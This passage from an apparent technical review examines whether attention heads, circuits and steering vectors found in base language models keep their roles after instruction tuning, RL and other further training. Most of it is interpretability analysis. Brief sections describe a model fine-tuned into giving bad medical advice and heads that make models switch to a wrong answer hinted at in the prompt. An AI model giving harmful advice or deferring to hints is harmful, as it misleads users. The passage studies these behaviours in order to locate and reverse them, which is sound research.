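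Truthfulness scores for heads in Mistral-7B, which was pretrained separately, correlated with Vicuna's at only 0.04 to 0.08. Both models have 32 layers of 32 heads, so if scores followed the same depth pattern in every model, these would have correlated too. A depth pattern specific to each model family could still explain part of the agreement within that family.

None of these correlations isolates the effect of instruction tuning. Vicuna was already instruction-tuned before the first measurement, so its figures reflect the effect of training a chat model to read images. The Qwen comparison starts from a base model, but its descendants were trained both to read images and to follow instructions. If scores stay similar after both changes, they would probably stay similar after instruction tuning alone, though this is an inference. The study includes two text-only pairs, Llama 2 7B with Vicuna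 and Qwen2.5-7B with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, but doesn't compare head scores within them. It uses them to test TruthProbe, its method for rescaling a tuned model's heads by the base model's scores.

### Why the scores might survive

The study attributes this to how little further training changes the attention weights. It measures the change as the Frobenius norm of the difference between two models' weights, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences. Averaged over layers and heads, the norm is about 0.03 between Vicuna and its LLaVA descendants and about 1.01 between Vicuna and Mistral. The changes from Vicuna to LLaVA are concentrated in the early layers, and the study argues that truthful heads remain truthful because they are in the middle and later layers.

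The contrast between 0.03 and 1.01 is convincing but limited evidence, and it agrees with the small change in weights between Llama 2 and Vicuna described earlier. The argument about layers is weaker. It relies on 16 of the top 20 heads in LLaVA-1.5 (80%) being in layers 10 to 31. Those layers are 22 of the model's 32 and hold 69% of its heads, so a random choice of 20 heads would put about 14 there. A better test would check whether the heads whose weights changed most also had the largest changes in score.

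The researchers also tested whether Vicuna and Mistral share truthfulness information in different coordinates. They treated each head's probe weights as a vector, matched the two models' vectors by position, and used Procrustes alignment to compute the single rotation that brings Vicuna's vectors closest to Mistral's. They then applied the rotated Vicuna probes to Mistral and compared the resulting accuracies with Mistral's own Truth Scores. The rotation raised the Pearson correlation from 0.10 to 0.31 and the Spearman correlation from 0.05 to 0.31.

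The study concludes that unrelated models partly share the information but represent it in different coordinates. That may be right, but some of the gain could come from fitting the rotation to Mistral's own probes. Repeating the procedure with Vicuna's probes in shuffled positions would show how much. Even if the whole gain is real, unrelated models agree much less after the rotation than models from the same family do without it.

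### Slices that are not heads

A detail in the study's appendix affects what all of these scores mean. It says that the researchers took the activations after the output projection, the step that multiplies by the output matrix, and then reshaped them into as many vectors as the layer has heads. By that point the heads have already been added together. In a 7B Llama model, cutting the combined vector into 32 consecutive slices of 128 numbers gives, for slice $j$ in layer $l$,

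$$y_l^{(j)} = \sum_{h=1}^{H} O_{l,h}^{(j)}\, z_{l,h}$$

where $O_{l,h}^{(j)}$ is the $j$-th block of 128 rows in head $h$'s output matrix. Every slice mixes contributions from all 32 heads, and slice 5 has no special connection with head 5.

A hypothetical layer with two heads, each outputting a single number, shows how misleading this can be. Head 1 outputs 1 for true answers and −1 for false ones, and head 2 outputs 0.5 or −0.5 at random. Through the output matrices, the layer adds the sum of the two numbers to one coordinate of the residual stream and head 1's number minus head 2's to another. A probe on each head's own output gets 100% for head 1 and 50% for head 2. But the sum and the difference are both positive for every true answer and negative for every false one, so a probe on either slice gets 100%, and both heads look truthful although only head 1 is.

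Elsewhere, the paper describes the probed vectors as the outputs of heads before the layer combines them, which would make them genuine heads. The more detailed parts of the paper suggest instead that they are slices of the combined output. The formula for TruthProbe multiplies each piece by a factor and adds the result directly to the residual stream, with no output matrix in between, so that matrix must already have been applied.

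If the scores do belong to slices, the correlations still show that the same coordinates of a layer's output carry information about truthfulness in related models, as expected if further training leaves the coordinates unchanged. But the correlations are not evidence that particular heads keep their scores, and a researcher could not use them to choose heads for ITI, which acts before the output matrix. Repeating the study on each head's own output $z_{l,h}$, with base models and their text-only tuned versions, would settle both this question and the one about image training.

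### Heads that retrieve facts from a long text

In *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) scored attention heads in two pairs of text-only models, Mistral-7B-v0.2 with its Instruct version and Qwen1.5-14B with its Chat version. They list the further training for both pairs as supervised tuning and RLHF.

They hid a short passage, the "needle", in a long and unrelated text, and asked a question that it answers. A head counts as copying a token if the token it attends to most is in the needle and is the same as the one the model is writing at that moment. If $g_h$ is the set of tokens that head $h$ copies and $k$ is the set of tokens in the needle, the head's retrieval score is

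$$\frac{|g_h \cap k|}{|k|}$$

A head that copies nine tokens of a ten-token needle scores 0.9. Wu and colleagues averaged this score over about 600 tests in each model, using three needles, 20 text lengths and ten positions in the text.

Attention-head scores in each base model had a Pearson correlation above 0.8 with those in its variants, including the variants made with instruction tuning and RLHF. Scores from different model families correlated below 0.1. The variants also include models trained further on long texts and one that developers expanded into a mixture of experts, a design in which each token uses only part of the network.

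This correlation is stronger evidence than the same correlation between Truth Scores would be, because only a few heads have high retrieval scores. Between 45% and 73% of heads never copy from the needle, and only 3% to 6% score above 0.1. Those few high scorers largely determine the correlation, as in the invented case of 50 active heads among 1,000. A correlation above 0.8 therefore suggests that most of the retrieval heads are the same before and after tuning. It does not prove this, because a handful of heads with very high scores could produce much of the correlation even if the weaker retrieval heads were different after tuning.

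A fixed list of retrieval heads is also a simplification, because different heads retrieve at different moments. *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic* (2026) compares the heads that retrieve at particular moments with a fixed set of top scorers. The Jaccard overlap falls as the fixed set grows from 20 to 50 and then 100 heads, because the heads retrieving at a given moment come from a long tail that a somewhat longer list still misses. Average scores could therefore stay the same after tuning even if tuning changed when the model uses these occasional heads.

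### Heads that choose between prompt and memory

*Rewired or Gated?* (Pandere, Ranka et al., 2026) provides the most direct evidence on whether the highest-scoring heads overlap before and after tuning. It compares the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen-2.5-3B and Gemma-3-4B on prompts that contradict what the model learned in training, such as the claim that the footballer Lionel Messi plays basketball. Each head is scored by how much a small change in its output would shift the model between the answer in the prompt and the answer learned in training.

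With a one-sentence false statement, the top ten heads in the two versions had a Jaccard overlap of 0.67 to 0.82, so they shared eight or nine heads. Random sets of ten from the 672 heads in Llama-3.2-3B would share 0.15 heads on average. The Spearman correlation over all heads was 0.82 to 0.91. Pandere and colleagues had decided in advance to call an overlap above 0.6 high and below 0.3 low.

They repeated the comparison with a longer false passage written to sound like evidence, and also compared connections between components. The table gives the number of shared heads and connections, calculated from their Jaccard figures, and the median layer of the important heads.

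| Model family | Heads shared in top 20, longer passage | Connections shared in top 50, one sentence | Median layer, base to tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 16 | 38 | 24 to 22 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 18 | 28 | 32 to 31 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 19 | 35 | 28 to 28 |

Tuning may not be the reason a few heads differ. Yang and colleagues found that two selections in a single model often differed on one head in five, whereas the selections from the base and tuned models differ on one or two in ten. The methods and tasks are different, so this comparison is only a rough guide.

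Tuning changed behaviour much more than it changed which heads scored highest. After a one-sentence false statement, the base models gave the prompt's answer 65% to 87% of the time, compared with 22% to 37% for the tuned models. Because tuning can change what a model does while leaving its most influential heads in place, Pandere and colleagues expect tools fitted to base models to carry over to tuned versions. Their overlap figures support this for the choice of heads, but they didn't test whether a base model's vectors or intervention strengths still work after tuning.

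### Heads that carry the task

Many models can work out a task, such as naming a country's capital, either from examples in the prompt ("Japan: Tokyo, Chile: Santiago, Egypt:") or from an instruction. In *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025) looked for the heads that carry information about the task in base and tuned models.

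They first averaged each head's output over prompts that specify the task. They then gave the model an uninformative prompt, such as one with the answers shuffled among the examples, and replaced the head's output with that average. The head's score is the resulting rise in the probability of the correct answer, so it measures a causal effect, unlike a probe's accuracy. They averaged the scores over about 50 simple tasks and kept the top 20 heads for examples and the top 20 for instructions.

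In both the base and tuned versions of Llama-3.2-3B, the sets of highest-scoring heads for examples and for instructions shared seven heads out of 20. In both versions of Llama-3.1-8B, they shared four. These numbers compare two kinds of prompt within one model, so they don't show how many heads stayed in each set after tuning. The seven heads shared in the base version of Llama-3.2-3B may not be the same seven shared in the tuned version.

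In the base models, the heads selected only for instructions were several layers deeper on average than those selected for examples. In the tuned models, the two groups were at almost the same depth, because the heads selected for instructions were in earlier layers. For the average to shift that much, some of the original instruction heads must have been replaced by others. Davidson and colleagues saw no sign that tuning had adapted the heads selected for examples, and suggest that tuning adds another way of working out the task from instructions.

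This is plausible, since ordinary text gives base models much of their training in using examples, and the further training adds instruction following. But part of the shift could come from the procedure. For each model, Davidson and colleagues used the five instructions that worked best and only the prompts the model answered correctly, so the base and tuned versions did not always receive the same prompts.

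The scores in the instruction ranking are also closer together, so noise can reorder the heads more easily. In the base Llama-3.1-8B, the top 20 heads for examples scored on average 4.8 times as high as the top 20 for instructions. In the tuned version, the ratio fell to 2.2 because scores for the chosen instruction heads rose from about 0.0028 to 0.0067, while those for the example heads barely changed. In Llama-3.2-3B, both sets of scores roughly doubled, so the pattern is not the same in every model.

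This suggests that the scoring prompt matters for an intervention on truthfulness. A researcher might rank heads on plain question-answer pairs in the base model and on instructions inside a chat template in the tuned one. The top heads may then differ because the prompts engage different heads, even if tuning has not changed the truthfulness heads. Scoring the tuned model with both kinds of prompt would separate the effect of the prompt from the effect of tuning.

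### Neurons, connections and reasoning training

The highest-scoring neurons overlap less between base and tuned models than the highest-scoring heads do. *Targeted Neuron Modulation via Contrastive Pair Search* (2026) selects the 200 most important neurons, the individual units inside MLP layers, for three tasks in two pairs of models. For refusal in Llama-3.2-1B, only 17 of the 200 were the same before and after tuning. The largest overlap was 58, for naming capitals in Qwen2.5-3B. The selected neurons stayed concentrated in the same layers. The paper concludes that tuning replaces the individual neurons, but models have far more neurons than heads, and scores near the cut-off may be so close that even two selections in the same model would differ. Repeating the selection in one model would show how much of the change comes from tuning.

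Pandere and colleagues found that the top connections between components overlapped less between base and tuned versions than the top heads did, in all three families. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman, 2026) reports a similar result for anchoring, the tendency of an irrelevant number in the prompt to pull an estimate towards it. In Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, instruction tuning left the important connections in broadly the same layers but changed which ones ranked highest. Small sets of connections chosen in one version also worked less reliably in the other. A head can therefore keep its high score while the parts of the model that use its output change.

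Training for reasoning can bring new heads into the top set. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) follows Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B through several kinds of further training and maps the heads that newly join the model's circuits for mathematical problems. Supervised training and distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's answers, both added many such heads. GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, added far fewer, scattered across the layers. This fits the earlier finding that reinforcement learning updates far fewer parameters than supervised tuning does. A head set chosen in a base model is therefore more likely to be incomplete in a reasoning model trained by distillation than in one trained by reinforcement learning alone.

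## Whether the same heads do the same work after tuning

In most tested cases, the heads a model relies on for a task before further training serve the same function afterwards. Further training often improves performance by making better use of those heads. It can also bring in other heads, so the original ones may account for less of what the tuned model does. The best-known study found its closest match between a base model and a tuned one where tuning had hardly changed performance, so it is weaker evidence about behaviours that tuning changes a lot.

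### From readable information to causal role

A high probe score does not show that the model uses a head's output. Suppose one head computes whether a statement is true and adds the result to the residual stream, and a head two layers later copies it. Probes on both heads would score well. But if the rest of the model responds only to the first head's contribution, removing the second head would not change the model's output.

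Ablation tests for this, but it can miss a head that the model normally uses, because other heads sometimes take over when that head is removed. In a circuit test, the researcher instead keeps only the chosen heads, replaces every other head's output with its average, and checks how much of the model's performance remains.

Patching can also show what a head passes on. In the ordinary version, a researcher runs one model on two inputs and copies a head's output from one run into the other. *Weight Patching* (2026) contrasts this with cross-model patching, which uses two models and a single input $x$:

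$$z^{\text{base}}_{l,h}(x) \leftarrow z^{\text{tuned}}_{l,h}(x)$$

If the base model then behaves more like the tuned one, the head's output carries part of the difference between them.

### Keeping track of objects in boxes

*Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2024) introduced cross-model patching and combined it with a circuit test on one task. Each prompt lists the contents of seven boxes, such as an apple in Box F and a computer in Box Q, and ends with "Box F contains the". The right next word is "apple", and a random guess among the seven objects would be right 14% of the time. The list names each object before its box, but the final sentence names the box first, so a model can't succeed by finding the same wording earlier in the prompt and copying the word after it.

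They compared LLaMA-7B with three models tuned from it: Vicuna-7B, Goat-7B and FLoat-7B. Goat and FLoat were both trained on arithmetic problems. Goat's developers used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them, while FLoat's training changed the weights directly. Arithmetic training raised accuracy on the box task from 66% to 82%, although the training data contained no boxes.

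To find the relevant heads in LLaMA-7B, Prakash and colleagues paired each of 300 prompts with a scrambled version that had different objects, labels and questions. They replaced the signal on one path between two components with the signal from the scrambled run, and measured how much the probability of the right word fell. They started with the heads that directly affect the final output, found the heads that feed those, and kept working backwards in the same way. They then discarded heads that contributed less than 1%, which left 72 heads in four groups.

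| Group | Heads | Where in the prompt they act | What they pass on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structure Readers | 5 | The box's label in the list | Information about that part of the list |
| Position Detectors | 20 | The box's label in the final sentence | The position of the right object in the list |
| Position Transmitters | 7 | The last word | The same position |
| Value Fetchers | 40 | The last word | The object itself |

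A head that acts at two places in the prompt counts as two heads. Four heads appear in more than one group, so the circuit contains 67 different heads.

Prakash and colleagues patched head outputs from one prompt into another to find out what information each group of heads passes on. In a shortened example, one prompt lists a book, a cup and a computer and asks about the third box. Another lists a document, a pot and a cross and asks about the first. If a head carries the position of the correct object, copying its output from the first prompt to the second should push the answer towards "cross", the third object in the second list. Most of the Position Detectors and Position Transmitters behaved this way. The same kind of test did not reveal what the Structure Readers contribute, so Prakash and colleagues named that group after the tokens it attends to.

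### The base model's circuit in three tuned models

Prakash and colleagues then ran the circuit test in all four models, using the unchanged list of heads from LLaMA-7B. They left the MLP layers intact.

| Model | Accuracy with all heads (%) | Accuracy with the circuit only (%) | Share recovered (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 66 | 66 | 100 |
| Vicuna 7B | 67 | 65 | 97 |
| Goat-7B | 82 | 73 | 89 |
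| FLoat-7B | 82 | 72 | 88 |

Ten random circuits of the same size, with the same number of heads at each place in the prompt, had average scores of 0% to 1%, so not just any 72 heads would work. But this baseline is easy to beat, because scores below 14% mean that the model had stopped naming objects from the list.

Prakash and colleagues also repeated the patching between prompts within each tuned model. Every group of heads with a known function kept that function, and the Value Fetchers performed theirs better than in LLaMA-7B. Prakash and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning enhances an existing mechanism rather than replacing it.

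The evidence for that conclusion is strongest where tuning changed accuracy least. Vicuna's accuracy was only one point above LLaMA-7B's, so its 97% shows that the heads kept working after tuning that barely affected the task. In the arithmetic models, 66 of the 82 points were there before tuning. The old circuit on its own accounts for less than half of the 16 points that tuning added: seven in Goat and six in FLoat.

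The arithmetic models may be the better guide for truthfulness, because tuning changed Vicuna's truthfulness much more than its performance on the box task. Even without an intervention, Vicuna scored 21 points higher than LLaMA-7B in the truthfulness tests by Li and colleagues. One task and three tuned models are too few to establish a general rule, and Prakash and colleagues say more of both are needed to find out whether the pattern is typical.

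### Where the extra heads came from

When Prakash and colleagues repeated the whole search in Goat and FLoat, they found a circuit of 175 heads in each. They describe these circuits as roughly supersets of the original and infer that fine-tuning added components.

The new circuits are only loosely "supersets" of the original, since each includes 54 of its 72 entries. Each keeps nearly all of the smaller groups but lacks 13 of the 40 Value Fetchers. The difference in size also depends partly on the procedure. Path patching ranks heads but does not set a cutoff, and Prakash and colleagues started with 90 candidates in LLaMA-7B and 200 in each arithmetic model. If they had started with 200 in LLaMA-7B, its circuit might have been much larger too.

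Another of their results suggests that the extra heads could already help with the task before tuning. When they kept only the 175 heads of Goat's circuit in LLaMA-7B, with its own weights, accuracy was 77%, 11 points higher than with the 72-head circuit or the whole model. Prakash and colleagues suspect that some of the heads outside Goat's circuit interfere with producing the right answer. Arithmetic training may therefore have increased the influence of heads that were already useful, or reduced the influence of heads that interfered, without creating anything new.

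The tuned models also stay more accurate than the base model when their Value Fetchers are removed. Removing the 40 Value Fetchers from LLaMA-7B cuts its accuracy from 66% to 19%, not far above chance. Removing all 68 from Goat leaves it at 41%, and removing all 68 from FLoat leaves it at 51%. Adding a vector to a head is not the same as removing the head, but these results suggest that an intervention on the heads found in a base model could have less control over a tuned model's answers, even if those heads all still have the same function.

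### Patching from one model into another

To find out which step had improved, Prakash and colleagues ran the same prompts through an arithmetic model and LLaMA-7B, then copied the outputs of one group of heads at a time from the arithmetic model into LLaMA-7B. The Value Fetchers' outputs alone raised LLaMA-7B's accuracy to match the arithmetic model's. The Position Transmitters' outputs also raised it substantially, but by less.

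This is good evidence that the models share coordinates, because LLaMA-7B's later layers could use vectors produced by a model with different weights. It is weaker evidence about which heads tuning improved. The Value Fetchers come at the end of the chain, so if the position signal gets better, they will attend to the right object more often even if their own weights stay the same. Prakash and colleagues also chose the patched heads from the arithmetic models' larger circuits, so for Goat they patched 56 Value Fetchers, including some that are not among LLaMA-7B's 40.

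An exploratory experiment from 2026 shows that the heads that carry the effect of training can be far from the weights that training changes. It used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and a version whose MLP layers had been trained further, which made it give bad medical advice. The researcher searched 784 heads and 224 slices of the MLP layers for places where copying the original model's outputs into the retrained one would restore good advice. The search selected 17 heads in layers 12 to 19 and no MLP slices.

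With those 17 outputs copied in, the retrained model gave safe answers to 27 of 36 new questions, up from 3, while the original model gave 30. An AI judge rated the answers without being told which model had produced them. On multiple-choice questions, the 17 heads shifted the model towards safe answers by 8.0 logits (the raw scores behind its probabilities), compared with 1.5 for 17 random components. But they also shifted it towards the right answer on unrelated science questions by 4.3, compared with 0.2 for the random set, so part of the effect may not be specific to medical advice. A repeat with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct raised safe answers from 3 to 19 out of 30.

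This patching requires running both models on every prompt, because the copied outputs change with the input. Methods such as ITI instead add a fixed vector, so a successful patch does not show that a fixed vector would work at the same heads.

### Reinforcement learning and the empty "think" block

*The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence that further training can act through heads already in use. They studied Qwen3 models, which have two modes. In thinking mode, the model writes out long reasoning before it answers. In non-thinking mode, the chat template inserts an empty "think" block (an opening and a closing marker with nothing between them), and the model answers directly.

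They trained models of three sizes on mathematics with GRPO, always in non-thinking mode. The 8B model's accuracy on 90 competition problems rose from 17% to 43%, compared with 74% for the original model in thinking mode. The trained models also wrote longer answers and used words such as "wait" more often, which suggested that training had partly restored the thinking behaviour.

To measure this inside the model, Zhu and colleagues ran the original model on the same text in thinking and non-thinking modes and took the average difference in its residual stream. On the resulting scale, the original model is at 0 in non-thinking mode and 1 in thinking mode. Training moved the 8B model to 0.56.

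The empty block can influence later tokens only through attention. To find the heads responsible, the experiment stopped the 5% of heads that attend most to the block from attending to it, and compared this with doing the same to a random 5%.

| Original model | Top 5% of heads blocked | Random 5% blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.78 | 0.03 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.88 | 0.04 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.66 | 0.02 |

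A few heads are therefore mostly responsible for keeping the original model in non-thinking mode. Zhu and colleagues then copied the output of one head at a time from the trained model into the original, giving both models the same text. In the 8B model, head (18, 19) alone reproduced 44% of the shift that training caused. The head in the same position reproduced 37% in the 4B model, and head (19, 13) reproduced 54% in the 1.7B model. They had ranked the heads on 30 texts, and on 60 others the figures were 44%, 37% and 56%, in the same order. In each model, the three heads with the largest effects were all among the 5% that attend most to the empty block. If three heads were chosen at random, an average of 0.1 would be in that 5%.

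In the same data, the head that scores highest on a descriptive measure is not always one of those with the largest patching effects. Head (4, 23) in the 8B model gives 64% of its attention to the empty block, more than any other head, but it is not among the three with the largest patching effects. Head (18, 19) gives the block only 25%.

The percentages for single heads, over all the heads tested, add up to about 250% in the 8B model and −40% in the 1.7B model, because the heads' effects interact and some heads work in the opposite direction. The percentages are therefore not shares of a fixed total. They measure a change in activations while the model reads a fixed text, not a change in accuracy.

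In a separate experiment on the 8B model, Zhu and colleagues tested whether the activations affect accuracy. They identified eight directions per layer that separate the two modes, then swapped the residual stream's components along those directions between the original and trained models while the models generated text. Giving the trained model the original's values removed 75% of its accuracy gain, and the reverse swap gave the original model 50% of that gain. Swapping eight random directions removed none of the gain and transferred 10%, while swapping the eight directions along which activations vary most removed 22% and transferred 25%. Each condition had only 180 answers, so the exact shares are uncertain, but the contrast with the random directions is large.

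Qwen3 had already gone through instruction tuning and reasoning training before this experiment, so the results are evidence about adding reinforcement learning to a tuned model. Going from a base model to a chat model could be more disruptive.

### Large changes in behaviour with the same heads

The box experiment's weakness was that the old circuit accounted for less than half of the improvement. In *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery*, Gupta and Gupta (2026) report a case where behaviour changed much more and the main heads stayed the same. Like Pandere and colleagues, they used prompts that contradict what the models had learned and counted how often the answer followed the prompt.

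They trained separate versions of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with several methods. The most effective was direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. It raised the share of answers that followed the prompt from 58.6% to 96.4% on the kind of questions used in training. In the 3B model, the share rose from 36.2% to 96.1%.

They then removed each head in turn from the starting model and from the trained ones, and listed the eight whose removal mattered most in each. The DPO model shared seven of its eight with the starting model at 1.5B and all eight at 3B. The same procedure on a fact-recall task picked out eight entirely different heads, so the heads for conflicting prompts are not simply important for every task. Removing them lowered the score on conflicting prompts by 6.76 and the recall score by only 0.35.

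The heads were ranked by the effect of removing them, so this overlap is better evidence of their role than an overlap in probe scores would be. But it covers only the top eight of the smaller model's 336 heads, and changes lower in the ranking could still matter. Gupta and Gupta also started from models that were already instruction-tuned, so they don't claim that the heads had this role in the base models.

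*Many Biases, One Circuit* includes base models and studies what happens when a multiple-choice prompt hints at a wrong answer, for example with "I think the answer is B". In three of the five tuned models, eight heads account for most of the resulting errors. Resetting those heads' outputs to their values without the hint reversed 69% to 92% of the switches to the wrong answer, while resetting random sets of eight heads reversed at most 8%.

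The researchers fine-tuned the Llama-3.1-8B base model on about 200 ordinary assistant examples that contained no hints. This was enough to make it follow hints in chat format at least as often as a model tuned on 939,000 examples. They had found their eight heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which Meta tuned separately from the same base. Resetting those heads in the newly tuned models reversed 54% to 73% of the switches, compared with at most 3% for random heads. The same heads therefore controlled this behaviour after two different kinds of tuning.

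The weights of the most important heads do not seem to explain how tuning changed hint-following. Copying the base model's query and output weights for these heads into a tuned model barely affected how often it followed hints. More likely, tuning changes the information that reaches the heads.

A test on a later stage of training supports this. Reinforcement learning made Tulu-3-8B and OLMo-2-7B more responsive to hints. The researchers swapped attention patterns between the versions before and after that stage, in six layers just below the heads that attend to the hint. The swap moved each version's responsiveness 61% to 73% of the way to the other's. In Tulu, swapping some of the first randomly chosen control sets of layers moved responsiveness just as far, but those sets included a layer with another important head. In a second round that avoided such layers, all 20 random sets in each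 model moved responsiveness less than 30% of the way.

These heads contribute only modestly when the model writes free-form answers, so the result may not extend to ordinary conversation. But it shows that a head can keep its role while the strength of the behaviour changes, which is another reason an intervention strength fitted before tuning may not suit the tuned model.

### What small, fully specified models show

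Nobody knows exactly which abilities pretraining produced in a large language model. Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) avoided this problem in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* by studying small transformers whose tasks they had defined themselves.

In the main experiment, Jain and colleagues first trained a model to count how often a letter such as "a" appears in a string, then fine-tuned it to count "b". In some of the training data, there was always exactly one more "b" than "a", so the model could get the right answer by counting "a" and adding one. When it had seen few examples of counting "b" in pretraining, the model took this shortcut. It did well on strings that followed the pattern and badly on others.

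The fine-tuned model kept its old ability to count "a"s internally. After fine-tuning with a small learning rate, removing just 5 to 15 neurons let the model count "a"s again and damaged its performance on the new task. A probe could also still read the number of "a"s from the fine-tuned model. Jain and colleagues call the small added part a "wrapper" because it changes the result of an old computation but leaves the computation in place.

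A similar pattern appeared in models that write short stories. After the models were fine-tuned to stop writing plot twists, 30 steps of training in the opposite direction brought twists back in 44% to 88% of stories, depending on the method. A model pretrained without twists reached 31% after the same number of steps.

The exceptions came with larger learning rates, which sometimes made the old ability harder to detect and could change where the model attended if the training data offered no shortcut. Developers usually fine-tune with a learning rate well below the one used in pretraining, which makes the wrapper pattern more likely. Still, these models are tiny and their tasks are narrow compared with instruction tuning.

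A wrapper in the later layers would make transfer less predictable, because it could change a vector's effect even if the original heads kept their role. For example, an intervention that raises a count would still raise the answer if the wrapper adds one to the count, but would lower it if the wrapper reverses the result.

### Signs that tuning spreads the work over more heads

Other studies emphasise how much changes. Zhao, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Supervised Fine-Tuning Achieve Rapid Task Adaption Via Alternating Attention Head Activation Patterns*, measured each head's influence before and after supervised fine-tuning on mathematics, coding and reasoning tasks. Their score multiplies a head's attention weights $\Gamma_{l,h}$ by the sensitivity of the model's error $L$ to those weights, and averages the result over $N$ examples:

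$$s_{l,h} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \Gamma_{l,h}^{\top}\,\frac{\partial L(x_i)}{\partial \Gamma_{l,h}}$$

Before tuning, a few heads had most of the influence. Afterwards, it was spread more evenly. The Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all heads have equal influence and close to 1 when one head has nearly all of it, fell. Kurtosis, which is high when a few heads have extreme scores, also fell.

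| Model | Gini, before to after | Kurtosis, before to after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 0.50 to 0.33 | 95 to 40 |
| Gemma-7B | 0.48 to 0.38 | 241 to 131 |
| OPT-6.7B | 0.42 to 0.38 | 51 to 24 |

The patterns of influence also became more specific to each task, and much of the change happened early in training. For solving mathematics problems by writing code, a weighted sum of the changes for mathematics and for coding accounted for 97% of the variation in how the heads' influence changed. Zhao and colleagues conclude that tuning combines heads the model already uses for simpler tasks.

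The original heads can keep their role even when influence is spread more evenly. Suppose four heads have influences of 10, 1, 1 and 1 before tuning, and 10, 4, 4 and 4 afterwards. The Gini coefficient falls from 0.52 to 0.20, although the first head is as influential as before and still ranks first. But its share of the total falls from 77% to 45%. A smaller share would fit the box experiment, where the tuned models coped better without their Value Fetchers. Zhao and colleagues did not test the effect of individual heads, and their score measures only how sensitive the error is to small changes in attention.

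Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating by Old Maps*, make the strongest case against assuming that the same components stay in charge. They fine-tuned Mistral-7B and Llama3-8B on narrow tasks and mapped the important connections between components throughout training. If $I(e)$ is the effect of connection $e$ on the output, their distance between the models before and after tuning is

$$D = \sum_e \left| I_{\text{after}}(e) - I_{\text{before}}(e) \right|$$

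The distance grew during training on every task, and much more for attention than for MLP layers. Many important components changed even on a gender task where the model's initial accuracy was above 85%. Chen and colleagues conclude that a map of a model's important components becomes unreliable after further training.

However, their distance measure doesn't distinguish between replacing connections and strengthening them. If tuning doubled the effect of every connection, the distance would be large even though their ranking would stay the same. When Chen and colleagues mapped the same model twice with different examples, the two rankings also agreed less for attention than for MLP layers, so some of the apparent change in attention may be noise.

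Studies that count new components also have this problem, because a small change in score near the cut-off can make a component count as new. *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis* (2025) keeps the top 5% of connections before and after fine-tuning. It finds that new components appear mostly in the middle and later layers, while the early layers change little. *Thinking Sparks!* counts a head as "emergent" if it is in the tuned model's circuit but not in the starting model's. Running the tuned model's circuit with the starting model's weights, as Prakash and colleagues did with Goat's 175 heads, would help show whether the new components could already do the work before tuning.

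## Reusing base-model head scores and vectors in a tuned model

If the same heads serve the same functions after tuning, researchers might be able to score heads or compute vectors once in the base model and reuse them in every model trained from it. Reusing head scores has mostly brought small gains, and the two largest come from tests in which the unmodified model scored suspiciously low. Reusing vectors has worked better. In one lineage, the base model's truthfulness vector steered the tuned models about as well as their own vectors did. But those vectors act on the whole residual stream rather than on individual heads, and no published study appears to have transferred ITI's heads and vectors from a base model to its chat version.

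### Scaling heads by their base-model scores

The most direct test for truthfulness is TruthProbe, the method proposed in *The Truth Stays in the Family*. It takes each head's Truth Score from the base model, which is the accuracy of a probe that separates truthful answers from hallucinated ones, and uses it to scale that head's output in the tuned model. If $o_{l,h}$ is the output of head $h$ in layer $l$, the attention step becomes

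$$x'_l = x_l + \mathrm{Concat}_h\left(g_{l,h}\, o_{l,h}\right), \qquad g_{l,h} = 1 + \lambda\, \tilde S_{l,h}$$

The multiplier $g_{l,h}$ is called a gate, $\tilde S_{l,h}$ is the normalised Truth Score and $\lambda$ sets the strength. In the tests on text, normalising means subtracting the layer's average score, so the gates in each layer average 1.

Suppose $\lambda$ is 6 and the heads in a layer have an average score of 0.60. A head that scores 0.70 gets a gate of 1.6, which makes its output 60% larger, while one that scores 0.50 gets a gate of 0.4. The gate reaches zero at a score of about 0.43, and below that the head's output changes sign. The paper describes the method as a soft adjustment that keeps every head active, but with $\lambda$ at 6 it could switch off or reverse a low-scoring head.

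TruthProbe transfers only head scores from the base model, using them to scale the tuned model's head outputs rather than adding a base-model vector. It could therefore work even in the earlier two-number example, where tuning rotated a head's truth direction and made the old vector useless, because the gate would still amplify the right head. A good result with TruthProbe is evidence that the same heads matter in both models, but not that vectors still work after tuning. (As discussed earlier, these "heads" may be slices of a layer's combined output.) Even when the researchers transferred the scores, they chose the strength $\lambda$ separately for each model by searching over held-out data.

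### Below chance on HaluEval

The main test for text models uses HaluEval, a benchmark in which the model reads a passage, a question and an answer, and judges whether the answer is factual or hallucinated. The researchers computed Truth Scores on 292 questions and tested on the other 9,708. They applied scores from Qwen2.5-7B to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and scores from Llama 2 7B to Vicuna (presumably version 1.5).

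In the table, recall is the percentage of positive cases that the model labels positive, and the false-positive rate is the percentage of negative cases it labels positive. F1 combines recall with precision, the percentage of positive labels that are correct.

| Tuned model | Scores used | Accuracy | F1 | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | None | 34.90 | 16.29 | 12.68 | 43 |
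| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Base model's | 37.35 | 17.24 | 13.05 | 38 |
| Vicuna 7B | None | 38.89 | 13.37 | 9.44 | 32 |
| Vicuna 7B | Its own | 38.53 | 29.15 | 25.30 | 48 |
| Vicuna 7B | Base model's | 48.47 | 57.17 | 68.82 | 72 |
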